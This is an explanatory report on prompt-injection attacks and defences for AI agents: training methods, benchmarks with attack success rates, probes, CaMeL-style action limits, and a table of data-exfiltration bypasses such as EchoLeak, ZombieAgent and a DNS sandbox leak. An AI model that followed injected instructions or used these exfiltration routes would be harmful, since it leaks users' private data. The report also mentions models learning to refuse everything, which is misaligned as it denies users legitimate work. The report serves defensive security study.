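A model in training can learn to refuse everything, because a model that always refuses never obeys the wrong source. OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (2026) tries to prevent this with training tasks varied enough that refusing every time doesn't score well overall. Each task gives the model a simple rule from a higher-ranked source, such as answering only "yes" or "no". An attacker model then writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the first model break the rule. A short program, rather than another model, checks whether the reply followed the rule.

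OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini on these tasks and reported that its average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The remaining 6% is still a high failure rate when an attacker can try repeatedly.

### Teaching the model to tell data from commands

*StruQ* (2024), by Chen, Piet and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a defence that is meant to work more like a parameterised query. The developer's software puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of the input, with reserved tokens marking the boundary. It also deletes those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't fake a boundary. This filter is a blocklist, but it can be complete because the developer chose the few strings it forbids.

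The model still has to learn what the boundary means. The researchers took ordinary training examples, each with an instruction, some data and a correct answer. In some of them, they added a second instruction to the data but left the correct answer unchanged. For example, if the task was to summarise a hotel review and the review contained an order to write something else, the correct answer was still the summary.

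*SecAlign* (2024), from an overlapping group of researchers, also shows the model the answer it should avoid. Each example has a good answer, which does the user's task, and a bad one, which follows the injection. Training reduces this loss:

L = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the loss falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. Unlike the loss in *StruQ*, which depends only on the good answer, this loss also falls when the bad answer becomes less likely.

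Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the good answer twice as likely and the bad one ten times less likely. The bracket is then log 20, about 3.0, and the loss is 0.55. If the bad answer instead becomes a thousand times less likely, the loss is 0.38. The loss and the probability of the bad answer can both keep falling without ever reaching zero.

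Both methods made simple attacks with fixed wording almost useless. Strings optimised by gradient search still often worked on models trained with *StruQ*, but in the developers' tests they worked less than 15% of the time on those trained with *SecAlign*. Stronger attackers later broke both, as the twelve-defence study showed.

### Training against an attacker that improves

Adversarial training replaces the fixed set of attacks with a search for new ones. In its ideal form, the developer chooses the model's weights θ to solve

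minimise over θ: the average over tasks x of [the maximum over attacks a of L(θ, x, a)]

The loss L is high when the model follows attack a during task x. The inner part finds the worst attack for each task, and the outer part adjusts the model to resist it. The cycle then repeats, because the changed model has different weaknesses.

Nobody can compute that maximum for text, since the number of possible attacks is practically endless. Developers instead use the worst attack their automated attacker can find, so the model learns little about attacks that the attacker never generates.

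*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, May 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version of this training. Google DeepMind simulated an assistant with private details about its user, such as a passport number, and gave it an email that an attacker controlled. The attack succeeded if the assistant called a tool to send those details to the attacker. Automated attackers revised their emails based on Gemini's responses.

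The researchers first tested defences that left the model unchanged, including warnings, markers around outside text, paraphrasing and a classifier. Some worked well against the original attacks but less well once attackers adapted. The researchers then collected successful attacks and trained Gemini to carry on with the user's task despite them. Attacks succeeded less often against Gemini 2.5, which had this training, than against Gemini 2.0, even when the attackers adapted. The researchers also found that a more capable model isn't automatically safer, since it may also be better at following the attacker's instructions.

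Gemini 2.5 Pro was later the main test model in the twelve-defence study. With no added defence, the search attack succeeded against it in every scenario. So a round of adversarial training had made attacks harder, but it hadn't stopped an attacker with hundreds of attempts.

### The automated attacker for Atlas

In December 2025, OpenAI described using a similar method to protect Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacking model can then revise the injection several times before submitting a final version. It gets a reward if the attack works.

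In an example from OpenAI, an attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user then asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While looking through the mail, the agent found the injected instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and released it to Atlas users. The updated agent recognised the email as an injection and warned the user.

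OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because it can see the agent's full reasoning and has more computing power. It can also find an attack and retrain the agent before anyone else discovers the same weakness. Lowd and Meek similarly hoped that a spam filter could adapt faster than the spammer. But one example shows that the process finds and fixes attacks without showing how many remain. OpenAI conceded at the time that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder later reported.

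OpenAI has since expanded this approach under the name GPT-Red. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training that makes the model more resistant to injected instructions while preserving its ability to complete legitimate tasks. On OpenAI's automated tests of indirect injection, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18. GPT-Red supplies both the training method and these tests, so attacks from an independent source are a better check.

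### The Gray Swan competition and benchmark

Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. In one of them, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Some approaches worked on several model families and in about half of the 41 scenarios, so attackers didn't always need a new approach for each model.

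The company then built a benchmark from the attacks that had worked on many of the models. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies contributed, as did companies that develop models. The version in Anthropic's September 2026 system card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attack succeeds if it makes the agent do something harmful, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unwanted payment.

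| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (best rival) | Not given | Not given | 9.2% |

Attacks succeeded against most of the other companies' models between 24% and 53% of the time in 15 attempts. The gap is more impressive because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special safeguards against injection, while the rivals' public versions may have included extra protection.

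The success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 also varied by task. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% of the time in coding, and never in other tool use.

Results from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable. The Decoder reported that on an earlier version, Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time when attackers had 15 attempts, less than half its September figure. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks between the two reports. Opus 4.5's 4.7% failure rate for a single attack comes from an even older benchmark, so comparing it with Fable 5.1's 0.1% doesn't measure progress accurately.

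OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra comes from a slightly different set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, so it can't be compared directly with the results in the table above. Attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between the two OpenAI models is valid and shows a large improvement against attacks that OpenAI hadn't generated itself.

Developers have also differed in how much injection testing they publish. In the spring of 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies. Anthropic had tested injections in tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and showed for some of these how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for known attacks on connectors, and Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI later dropped the connector test because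 recent models passed it almost every time.

### A cyber filter that passed requests to an older model

Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, is a harder test than the fixed collection. Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models, then runs it against newer ones on the same 40 coding scenarios. The stronger version also trained on more varied attacks.

The table shows the share of attempts that worked on each model with reasoning on. Anthropic runs the probes on tool results to flag anything that looks like an injected instruction.

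| Model | First attacker | First attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Fable 5.1, the best model on the fixed benchmark, did much worse here than the smaller Sonnet 5. Anthropic found that this was almost entirely because Fable 5.1 had answered few of the requests itself. The public version of the model has a cyber filter, a classifier meant to stop people from using it for hacking. When the filter blocks a request, the software can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first attacker's test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response.

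Opus 4.8 followed the injection in 9.77% of the requests it handled. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself and never followed the injection. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests and followed the injection in about 89% of those. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and again never followed the injection.

Those zeros suggest that the newer model is very resistant. If the attempts had been independent, a true failure rate above 0.8% would be unlikely to produce no failures in 369 attempts, and a rate above about 0.1% would be unlikely to produce none in 2,826. But Fable 5.1 saw only the requests that the cyber filter let through. The filter may have removed the most dangerous attacks and left easier ones, so the test doesn't show how the model would do without it.

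The higher figure is the relevant one for users, because the product uses the same filter. Attackers who know that the filter sends requests with security-related wording to an older model also have a reason to include such wording. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect one another.

Using the older model didn't always make attacks more likely to succeed. On the fixed Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 4.8 answered 23% of Fable 5.1's requests, including about half of those in coding. Attacks succeeded in one of Opus 4.8's 1,653 runs and four of Fable 5.1's 5,471, so Opus 4.8 resisted the benchmark's known attacks about as well as its successor. But Shade, which had been refined against earlier Claude models, was far more successful against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5.1.

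### What the probes add

The probes stopped nearly four in five of the attacks against Fable 5.1 that would otherwise have worked. About 22% still got through with the first attacker (2.05 / 9.26) and 23% with the stronger one (12.80 / 56.87). Unlike a list of suspicious phrases, a probe can use what the model has already computed about a text's meaning, and it can check tool results from any source.

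The probes helped Sonnet 5 much less. With the stronger attacker, 81% of the attacks that would have worked without the probes still worked. The probes' effect therefore depends on the model and on the attacks that succeed against it. In the computer-use tests, the probes made no difference to Fable 5.1, though only two of 2,800 attacks had succeeded without them.

Even Fable 5.1, which stopped most attempts, failed in most scenarios when an attacker had 200 tries. With the probes, the first attacker broke 18 of the 40 scenarios, down from 31, but the stronger attacker still broke 36, down from 38.

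### Opus 5 in the browser

The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers, after attackers failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. A newer test shows how much of that protection comes from the model. Anthropic built 110 web environments, kept them out of training, and used them to test its models in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Professional testers developed the attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7. Each environment allowed ten attempts.

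Without safeguards, 2.09% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, and attackers got through in seven of the 110 environments. No attempts succeeded with auto mode on. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that checks the agent's actions, so this result doesn't show how well either would work alone. Anthropic turned off the safeguards only for comparison, because Cowork always runs the probes.

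The true failure rate could also be above zero. If auto mode failed in 2.7% of environments like these, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 110. The testers had also developed their attacks against an older model, so the experiment doesn't show how auto mode would do against an attacker who could study it and adapt.

Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%). Twenty of these came after the cyber filter had handed over to Opus 4.8, which happened in 11% of attempts. About one attack in six worked when Opus 4.8 took over, compared with fewer than one in 100 when Fable 5.1 answered itself. VentureBeat had reported that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 about 31% of the time in an earlier browser test before safeguards engaged. With auto mode on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded.

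### A different ranking on office work

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* puts attacks into long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It adapts attacks that the company's researchers found in real products, including attacks that steal data or install ransomware. Two of the newest models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, did best.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error (95%) |
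|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The differences between neighbouring models near the top are within the margins of error, so their exact order means little. But Fable 5.2 did worse than Gemini 4 Carbon in PromptArmor's test, whereas Anthropic's models had beaten all their rivals on the September Gray Swan benchmark. The two results don't contradict each other, because Gemini 4 wasn't in the Gray Swan comparison and PromptArmor ran every model at medium reasoning effort. PromptArmor also sells security products, so it has an interest in finding attacks that work. A company choosing a model would still reach a different conclusion depending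 on which test it used.

Recent training has made a large difference on both tests. OpenAI's failure rate fell by more than two-thirds on each between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. PromptArmor's results also vary so widely between models that the choice of model can matter more than many of the filters a developer might add.

### Why training covers channels nobody listed

Text from every inbound channel, whether an email, a calendar entry or a web page, ends up in the one sequence of tokens the model reads. A model that has learned to ignore instructions from outside sources can therefore ignore them even when they arrive through a channel its developer never considered. If Copilot had ignored the instructions in the EchoLeak email, it wouldn't have written the link, and the gaps in Microsoft's link filter and domain list wouldn't have mattered.

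An OpenAI experiment gives some support for this. OpenAI put an agent in a simulated environment with a message board, stored in the browser's local files, that the agent hadn't been asked to use. Messages on the board encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the messages. A filter designed for emails and web pages might not have checked such a board. OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra's training included anything similar, so the result doesn't prove that the model applied its training to a new channel.

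The protection from training also varies by channel. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed injections into the chat, but failed more often when the injections came through tools and outside content. Fable 5.1's results on the Gray Swan benchmark varied between screens, code and other tools. One possible reason is the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, in which a model treats text from a tool as the user's because it sounds like the user. Training can weaken this tendency, but a new channel may carry text in a style that the training didn't cover.

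### Why the protection remains a probability

A language model gives some probability to every possible next token. Training makes the tokens that begin a harmful tool call less likely, but not impossible. The same injection can therefore fail on one run and succeed on the next, as the restructuring email did in OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT. Changing the surrounding text can also change the probability of those tokens, so an attacker can keep rewording the injection until that probability rises.

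The correct behaviour is also hard to specify. A programmer may ask an agent to install a package by following the instructions on its web page, and an assistant may have to do what the user's manager asked in an email. A model trained to ignore all such instructions could not do either task. Developers instead train the model to judge whether an instruction fits what the user wanted, but an attacker can write one that seems to fit.

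Reasoning can help the model make that judgement, but not reliably. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.57% of the time with reasoning off and 0.18% with it on. In the coding tests with the stronger attacker, reasoning halved Sonnet 5's failure rate but raised Opus 5's from 84.94% to 90.93%.

The rates above apply only to a particular model, task and attacker. Without probes, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.07% of the time when it operated a computer and 56.87% of the time when the stronger attacker targeted its coding. The models' ranking also depended on the attacker. Opus 5 resisted the first coding attacker better than Fable 5.1 did, but the stronger one succeeded against Opus 5 in more than nine out of ten attempts. A company can measure the rate for its own tasks using the best attacks it can find, but future attackers may find better ones.

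## Limiting what a deceived model can do

A developer who expects some injections to succeed can use ordinary software to limit what the agent can do, and those limits hold even when an attacker has completely deceived the model. Some limits remove a capability, while others let the agent keep its tools but control which data can go where.

### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal data through an agent that can access private data, reads text that strangers may have written, and can send information out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named this combination and advised users to avoid it entirely, since removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft.

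GitHub's official connector for AI agents let an agent read both the user's private projects and public problem reports, which anyone can file. The agent could also propose code changes in public. An attacker could therefore file a report telling the agent to copy private material into a public proposal. Users can also create this combination of abilities by installing a mail tool from one company and a web tool from another, and neither company can prevent that.

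An email assistant needs access to the mailbox, and strangers can write to it, so usually the only capability that can be removed is sending data out. Willison considers this by far the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making the system much less useful. With email, though, the user then has to send every reply by hand.

A deceived agent that can't send data out can still delete files or change records. Willison quotes a broader rule from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues: once an agent has read untrusted text, its developer must make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with serious consequences.

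### Capping the damage

OpenAI's source-and-sink analysis leads to a similar design, except that a developer can restrict a sink without removing it. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The company gives the worker rules but expects that some customers will still succeed by lying or making threats. Its software therefore limits how much the worker can refund to each customer, which doesn't require detecting a lie. OpenAI advises developers to consider what controls a human in the same job would have and apply them to the agent.

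Suppose a company limits refunds to $50 per customer. A worker who believes every lie can lose no more than that to each customer, but an attacker with 200 accounts can collect $10,000. The company can add a limit of $1,000 a day across all customers, though an attacker who uses it up will keep honest customers from getting refunds that day. Information is harder to cap than money, because a single short message can contain a password.

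OpenAI applies this thinking to data leaving a ChatGPT conversation. If the software detects that a web address would carry information the assistant learned in the conversation, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation or blocks the request. This check covers page visits in Atlas, and both searches and page visits in deep research. OpenAI says most attacks it sees fail earlier because the model refuses, so the check is meant to catch the rest.

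### How CaMeL handles an email

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) lets an agent read text from strangers and still use powerful tools. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an assistant into a planning model that can use tools and a reading model that can't.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) discusses an example in which the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

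1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the reading model, which has no tools and can return only an email address.
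4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. The email may contain a stranger's text, so its label marks it as untrusted. The address came from the email, so it gets the same mark.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function. In this example, the policy always allows fetching mail but allows sending it only to a trusted recipient. If the software doesn't recognise the address, it asks the user.

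If the email contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the last month of messages, the reading model may try to obey, but it can only return a wrong address. The program has no step that forwards old messages, and the email cannot add one.

The attacker can still make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that Willison's original design had no protection against this. CaMeL's interpreter addresses it by labeling the address as coming from an untrusted email and enforcing a policy that blocks sending anything there without approval.

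### What CaMeL guarantees

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* gives CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded.

CaMeL's main guarantee is that text from outside can't add a tool call to the plan. The guarantee holds however the attacker words the injection, so repeated attempts don't improve the attacker's chances.

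Outside text can still make an answer wrong. If the user asks for a summary of a document, an injection in the document can make the summary misleading, and CaMeL is not designed to prevent this. The guarantee also holds only if the user's request is trustworthy. If the user pastes in a stranger's text, the planning model reads it as part of the request.

The labels can also fail to follow information. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes one that computer scientists have known about since the 1970s. Suppose a program isn't allowed to reveal whether a bank balance is above a threshold. It starts with two values, A and B, both set to "yes" and labelled public. If the balance is high, the program changes A to "no", and A becomes secret. If A is still "yes", the program changes B to "no". Finally, if B is "yes", the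 program sends an email.

When the balance is high, A is "no", so the program skips the step that would change B. B stays "yes" and public, and the email goes out. When the balance is low, B becomes "no" and no email goes out. The recipient can therefore tell whether the balance is high from whether an email arrives. CaMeL updates labels only on steps that run, but here the information comes from a skipped step. An attacker can't create such a program by injecting an email, so the attack would need a plan that already had this structure.

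Garby and colleagues found another leak in the software that surrounds the interpreter and restarts the program after a policy blocks it. Each run can reveal one bit of a secret through whether the policy blocks the program, so a six-digit code takes 20 runs.

LLMbda is a programming language for agents that labels every value. A proof-checking program has verified its security properties, but the proofs don't rule out leaking information through whether a program finishes. In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The LLMbda agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off. Turning those policies on halved CaMeL's score, a large loss in exchange for protection against attacks like the swapped address.

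### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no policies set. One agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague named Julie.

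The researchers put an injection in the database. The database agent and the coordinator treated it as untrusted data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator then included a summary containing the injection in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

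The researchers' remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, much as a parameterised query does. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new arrangement. The 0.2% understates the risk from the remaining gap, because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it, as the researchers did.

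Planning in advance is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the planning model can't see what is on the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the model write a plan with alternatives for whatever might appear. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of the best unrestricted agents.

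An attacker can't add steps to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. For example, many plans include a step that closes cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it, which took it to the attacker's website.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

An agent can plan to pay a bill before reading it, but it can't plan ahead to do whatever an email asks, because the steps depend on what the email says. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan as it worked, so AgentDojo barely measures this weakness. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of six such tasks.

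Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require the agent to replan along the way and include helpful instructions from outside sources, such as a checkout page that might tell the agent to log in first. The table compares CaMeL with two more flexible systems. Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates. DRIFT makes a plan but allows departures from it if another check approves them.

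| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks that succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% | 52% | 21% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7% | 2% | 25% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 1% | 37% | 1% |

CaMeL scored zeros because every task needed steps that its fixed plan couldn't contain. It would be able to do many of the tasks in an ordinary workload. Some of the researchers also developed DRIFT, which did best of the three. MetaSecAlign, the model trained to ignore injections, completed 55% of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 9% of the time. But those attacks were fixed, and adaptive attacks had broken MetaSecAlign in 96% of AgentDojo scenarios.

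Action limits have had far less adaptive testing than filters and trained models. In a small test in *Adaptive Evaluation*, Progent cut the success rate of a standard attack against a Qwen2.5-7B agent from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then disguised the attack as a step the user had already authorised, hoping the model that writes Progent's rules would permit it, but this version succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

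That evidence is encouraging but weak. The researchers tried one handwritten attack on a small model, and the disguise may also have made the agent less likely to obey the attack. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed during standard attacks from 45% to 27%.

### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a simpler limit that removes most of the ways ChatGPT can send data out. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June, according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The setting is optional, and OpenAI says most users don't need it. The table is based on OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, as of December 2026.

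| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images from the web in answers | May not appear |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Network access for code written in Canvas | Off |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off |
| Connected apps | Depends on the account and its administrator |
| Memory, uploaded files and shared conversations | Unchanged |
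| Network access in Codex, the coding agent | Unchanged |

Opening a stored copy of a page sends nothing to the website's owner. An attacker therefore learns nothing from the address or from which page ChatGPT chose, so letter-by-letter leaks like ZombieAgent's don't work through browsing. By contrast, OpenAI's exact-address check can't prevent those leaks when the attacker's pages are already in the index.

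Lockdown Mode doesn't stop injections from reaching the model, and an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. Data can also still leak through connected apps. In workspaces that an organisation manages, Lockdown Mode doesn't switch off every app, and administrators choose which actions to allow. OpenAI advises them not to enable an action that changes something unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result, which can be hard to judge. For example, Microsoft let Copilot Cowork send messages to the user's own account without approval, and images in those messages leaked files.

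Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat when a task needs live browsing, but this removes the protection from any private data in that chat. Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because it doesn't rely on a model to make the decision. He also concluded from its existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

### Writing policies and approving actions

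Someone has to decide what each tool may do with each kind of data, and keep those decisions up to date. CaMeL's developers list this among its main limitations. A company that uses CaMeL for email must define which recipients are trusted, and the definition may differ for a lunch invitation and a salary list. Willison doubts that ordinary users can write such policies, since after two decades in application security he still hasn't fully worked out Amazon's permission system. Progent has a language model write the policies, but Li and colleagues found that the model struggled to assign the right permissions when an agent had many tools.

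Mistakes in the labels are just as serious. FIDES, another system that tracks where data came from, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

When a policy can't settle a case, the software usually asks the user, and users get used to agreeing. Willison describes an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands.

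Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, and people may be more careful with their own files than paid testers are. But a refusal rate of 13.6% is far too low for approvals to be the main protection. A system that rarely asks, and shows exactly what it would send and to whom, may get more careful answers.

Action limits can also make an agent slower and more expensive. In tests by Wang and colleagues, some of these defences raised costs to as much as three times normal. Others refused so early that the agent couldn't do complex tasks.

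### How an action limit differs from a channel filter

An action limit allows only listed data flows, whereas a channel filter checks one route for attacks. Microsoft's link filter for Copilot, for example, had to recognise every way of writing a link. CaMeL's email policy checks where the recipient's address came from and whether the user trusts it, so it doesn't depend on how the attacker wrote the injection.

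A limit differs less from a blocklist when it allows data to reach outsiders. For example, a list of trusted domains blocks every domain it doesn't name, but attackers still got data out through domains on the list.

A limit also can't block an action that the software enforcing it doesn't detect. ChatGPT runs code in a sandbox that was supposed to have no direct access to the internet, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a way out that OpenAI had missed. Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's numeric address through the Domain Name System (DNS). A lookup for a name within an attacker's domain normally reaches a server that the attacker controls. Code in the sandbox could therefore send out private data by putting it in the name, even though ordinary connections were blocked. The Hacker News (2026) reported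 that OpenAI fixed the leak on 20 February and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

Since the 1970s, security engineers have required that software enforcing a policy check every action, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. The DNS leak violated the first requirement. To meet it, OpenAI's engineers have to find every way the sandbox can communicate with the outside, but they don't have to predict what an attacker might write.

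## Where a defence has to sit: the cases and arguments compared

Researchers got data past every outbound defence in this table. The last column counts from the repair to the next bypass they reported.

| Defence and what it checked | What got round it | Repair | Kind of repair | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's url_safe: image addresses, by secret criteria | Redirects on bing.com, storage on windows.net | Unpublished changes, summer 2025 | Unknown | Unclear |
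| ChatGPT's deep research: little check on addresses the agent opened | Private data added to an address (ShadowLeak) | Ban on altering addresses | New rule | Under two months |
| ChatGPT's ban on altering addresses | A ready-made address for each character (ZombieAgent) | Undisclosed; OpenAI described its public index six weeks later | Probably a new rule | Letter-by-letter leaks still possible |
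| Claude's web_fetch: where an address came from | A chain of links, one per letter | No following links on fetched pages | New rule | No later bypass known |
| Claude's sandbox: domain | Upload to an attacker's account at Anthropic | Only the session's own token works | New rule | No later bypass known |
| Writer: image domain | Rented space on cloudfront.net | No images or clickable links | Channel closed | No later bypass known |
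| GitHub Copilot Chat: signed image addresses | The order of the addresses | No images | Channel closed | No later bypass known |
| Superhuman: image domain | A form on docs.google.com | Several patches | Unknown | No later bypass known |
| Salesforce Agentforce: image domain | A listed domain that had expired | List corrected, and links checked too | Corrected list and new rule | No later bypass known |
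| Microsoft 365 Copilot: form of links, image domain | Footnote-style links, a Teams preview service (EchoLeak) | Footnote-style links and images stripped from outside content | One more bad thing named | About a year |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: code in finished answers, image domain | An image that loaded early, through Bing (SearchLeak) | Undisclosed | Unknown | Under six months |

Most of these defences checked for a feature that safe requests usually have, such as a reputable domain or an unaltered address. The attacker then found a request that passed the check and still carried data to an outsider.

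Closing the channel is the most dependable repair, though users lose their images and links. A new rule can still be weak. For example, the ban on altering addresses lasted the shortest time of any repair with known dates, because ChatGPT could still leak data by choosing among addresses it hadn't altered. Microsoft's repair after EchoLeak lasted longer, but SearchLeak used another route and didn't need to bypass it. Some repairs with no known bypass are recent, or protect products that probably attract fewer researchers than ChatGPT.

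The inbound filters have a different record.

| Filter and what it checked | What got round it | Repair | Kind of repair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot's classifier: wording of emails | Instructions addressed to the employee (EchoLeak) | Undisclosed | Unknown | Emails carried attacks again in 2026 (ReLeak) |
| Text classifier in Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest | Notes that read like office mail | Updated classifier | More bad text recognised | It caught 49% of second-round attacks |
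| Learned spam filters: word frequencies | Innocent words added to spam | Retraining on examples of the attack | More bad text recognised | They stopped the old words; the study didn't test new ones |

The known inbound repairs extended the filter to recognise more bad text. An outbound rule can check a fact that software records, such as whether an address was public before the conversation began, while an inbound filter that judges wording has no such fact to check. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* recommends placing the security boundary at outgoing requests, because there are endless ways to phrase an injection and comparatively few ways for software to fetch something. Engineers can still overlook some of these ways to fetch, as the leak through domain-name lookups in ChatGPT's sandbox showed.

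### The argument against inbound filters

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model acts on any text it can interpret.
2. A filter weaker than the model misses some of that text.
3. A filter as strong as the model can itself be deceived.
4. So no inbound filter is both complete, meaning that it stops every injection, and usable, meaning that it lets ordinary text through.

The conclusion has to include usability because a filter that blocks everything is complete.

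### Does the model act on any text it can interpret?

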